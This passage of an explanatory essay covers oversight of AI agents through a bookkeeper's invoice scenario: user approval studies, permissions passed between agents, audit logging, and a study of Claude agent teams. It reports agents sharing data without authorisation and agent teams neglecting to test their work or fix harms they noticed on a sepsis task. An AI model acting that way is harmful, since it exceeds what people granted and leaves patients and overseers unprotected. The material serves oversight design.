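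One group of users approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The last group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
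| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with written rules blocked the least overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. "Allow" rules automatically let through only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported a strong sense of control.

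The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the user, but people approved almost half of them. A better detector would not have prevented these approvals, because the reviewer had already caught every case.

The study has several limitations. No real money or data was at stake, and some of the overreach was arguably useful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which everyone in the rules group who was asked allowed. People who had chosen "never" for a category got no questions about it, so those who did answer may have been more permissive. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between written rules and approving every action remained reliable. Yan also added participants to the rules group late, though the result was similar without them.

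The evidence counts against rules that only defer the decision, but there is little evidence about firm rules. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking any required action, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They didn't know what would come up that day. The bookkeeper knows the work much better and could write "never pay an account I haven't approved" with little risk of blocking a legitimate payment.

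It is harder to agree on how a system should learn such rules. Yan suggests that when a user repeatedly approves the same recipient, the system could ask them to confirm a rule allowing that recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A tired user could confirm the proposed rule just as carelessly, and it would then apply to every later request for that recipient. Suggested rules are therefore reasonable for meeting invitations but a bad choice for payments.

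### Does an approval cover the next agent?

Suppose the bookkeeper has let the assistant read November's invoices, and the assistant hands the job to the checker. One view is that the approval covers the checker too, because the bookkeeper approved a piece of work rather than a particular model loop. Some would let the checker inherit the assistant's permissions for the same reason. Asking the bookkeeper again about the same invoices would provide no new information and would add to approval fatigue.

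The bookkeeper agreed to one agent using the data for one purpose, and a handoff can change both the agent and the purpose. An essay published by O'Reilly describes an assistant with access to customer transactions that asks a second agent to summarise them. The second agent then works with customer records although no policy granted it access, which the essay calls a *ghost permission*. In another example, an agent passes revenue figures to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service without anyone's approval. The NSA calls the general problem *unverified task propagation*, in which agents or servers pass tasks along without checking their origin, scope or intent.

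The user may also have trusted the first agent for reasons that don't apply to the second. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% of respondents were more willing to grant a request from a tool or vendor they trusted. One interviewee said "you can't really perceive" what sub-agents are doing or which instructions they are following.

Attaching the approval to a described action works better than attaching it to an agent, as both answers do. If the bookkeeper approves one payment of €4,200 to a named supplier's account for invoice 1051, any of the company's own agents with the right to pay could carry it out, but only once and only on those terms. Sending the invoices to the accounting firm's agent is a different action that needs its own approval, because the data leaves the company. If an approval is as broad as "reconcile the month's invoices", the next agent still has to guess what it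 covers.

### What a log must hold

If a payment turns out to be wrong, the company needs to find out who authorised it. Surapani and colleagues set three conditions for any agent action with serious consequences: it must be traceable to a person, it must stay within what that person delegated, and the person must be able to contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three.

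They also separate two histories that an investigator needs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other where the content came from. For the payment of invoice 1047, a log would need entries like these:

| Entry | In the invoice case | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | The bookkeeper asked for November's reconciliation | Who started the work |
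| Each handoff and its limits | The assistant gave the checker read-only access | Whether each agent stayed within its grant |
| The approval, including what the screen showed | Amount, account, answer and time | What the person agreed to |
| The tool call | Agent, tool, exact arguments and result | What happened |
| The sources behind the call | The checker's report and the email it had read | Whose text may have caused it |

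A token that records the chain of actors helps with the second entry, but doesn't cover approvals or sources. A shared account is worse, because the actions of all the agents using it look the same in the log. The client name in an MCP request can't reliably identify the agent either, because it is unverified.

The NSA wants companies to log every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result, which would reveal later tampering. The log should let an investigator follow a sequence of actions across sessions. It should also feed the company's existing security monitoring and help detect odd patterns, such as repeated malformed requests or failed authorisations.

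According to the NSA, MCP's specification gives only basic guidance on logging and leaves audit requirements to implementers, many of whom keep no log or record only minimal operational data. The July 2026 revision didn't close this gap, and it deprecated MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year.

Several agents may each keep a log and still leave no record of the chain of delegation between them. The O'Reilly essay describes a message to a customer that passed through four agents and two protocols, none of which recorded the delegation. An investigator could find the system that sent the message but not the decision behind it. The essay's author is developing a protocol for this problem and so has an interest in stressing it, but the advice to record each handoff as it happens doesn't depend on that protocol.

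How a log records approvals affects fairness as well as security. If the log records only "approved by the bookkeeper", the bookkeeper gets the blame even if the screen hid the account number. In Yan's study, 33 of the 35 people with written rules approved at least one action nobody had asked for. The design of the approval process deserves much of the blame for a mistake this common.

### When every agent leaves the check to another

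Even a complete log can show that each agent did its own part and none checked the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this problem with Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

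The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

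Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice harm, and to try to fix harm they had noticed. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker in the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. Naming one coder as safety lead helped reliably, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the models, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. A safety document written by the project manager added 15 points on its own, apparently by making the coders more cautious. The two measures together added 32 points and were also the most reliable option on the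 news task.

The experiments involved no attackers or approval requests and covered only one developer's models. But the invoice case has the same structure. The checker may assume the assistant will compare the invoice with the original order, while the assistant assumes the checker already has. Making one agent responsible for the whole reconciliation would remove that ambiguity.

Adding a safety lead could also create a new risk, because the lead in the study could change any file in the project, which is the kind of broad write authority that narrow grants are meant to prevent. The company might prefer a lead that can read everything and stop a payment but can't make one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test such a lead, and a related arrangement, in which coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Until someone tests it, the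 bookkeeper should remain responsible for the result and also read the lead's findings before approving a payment.
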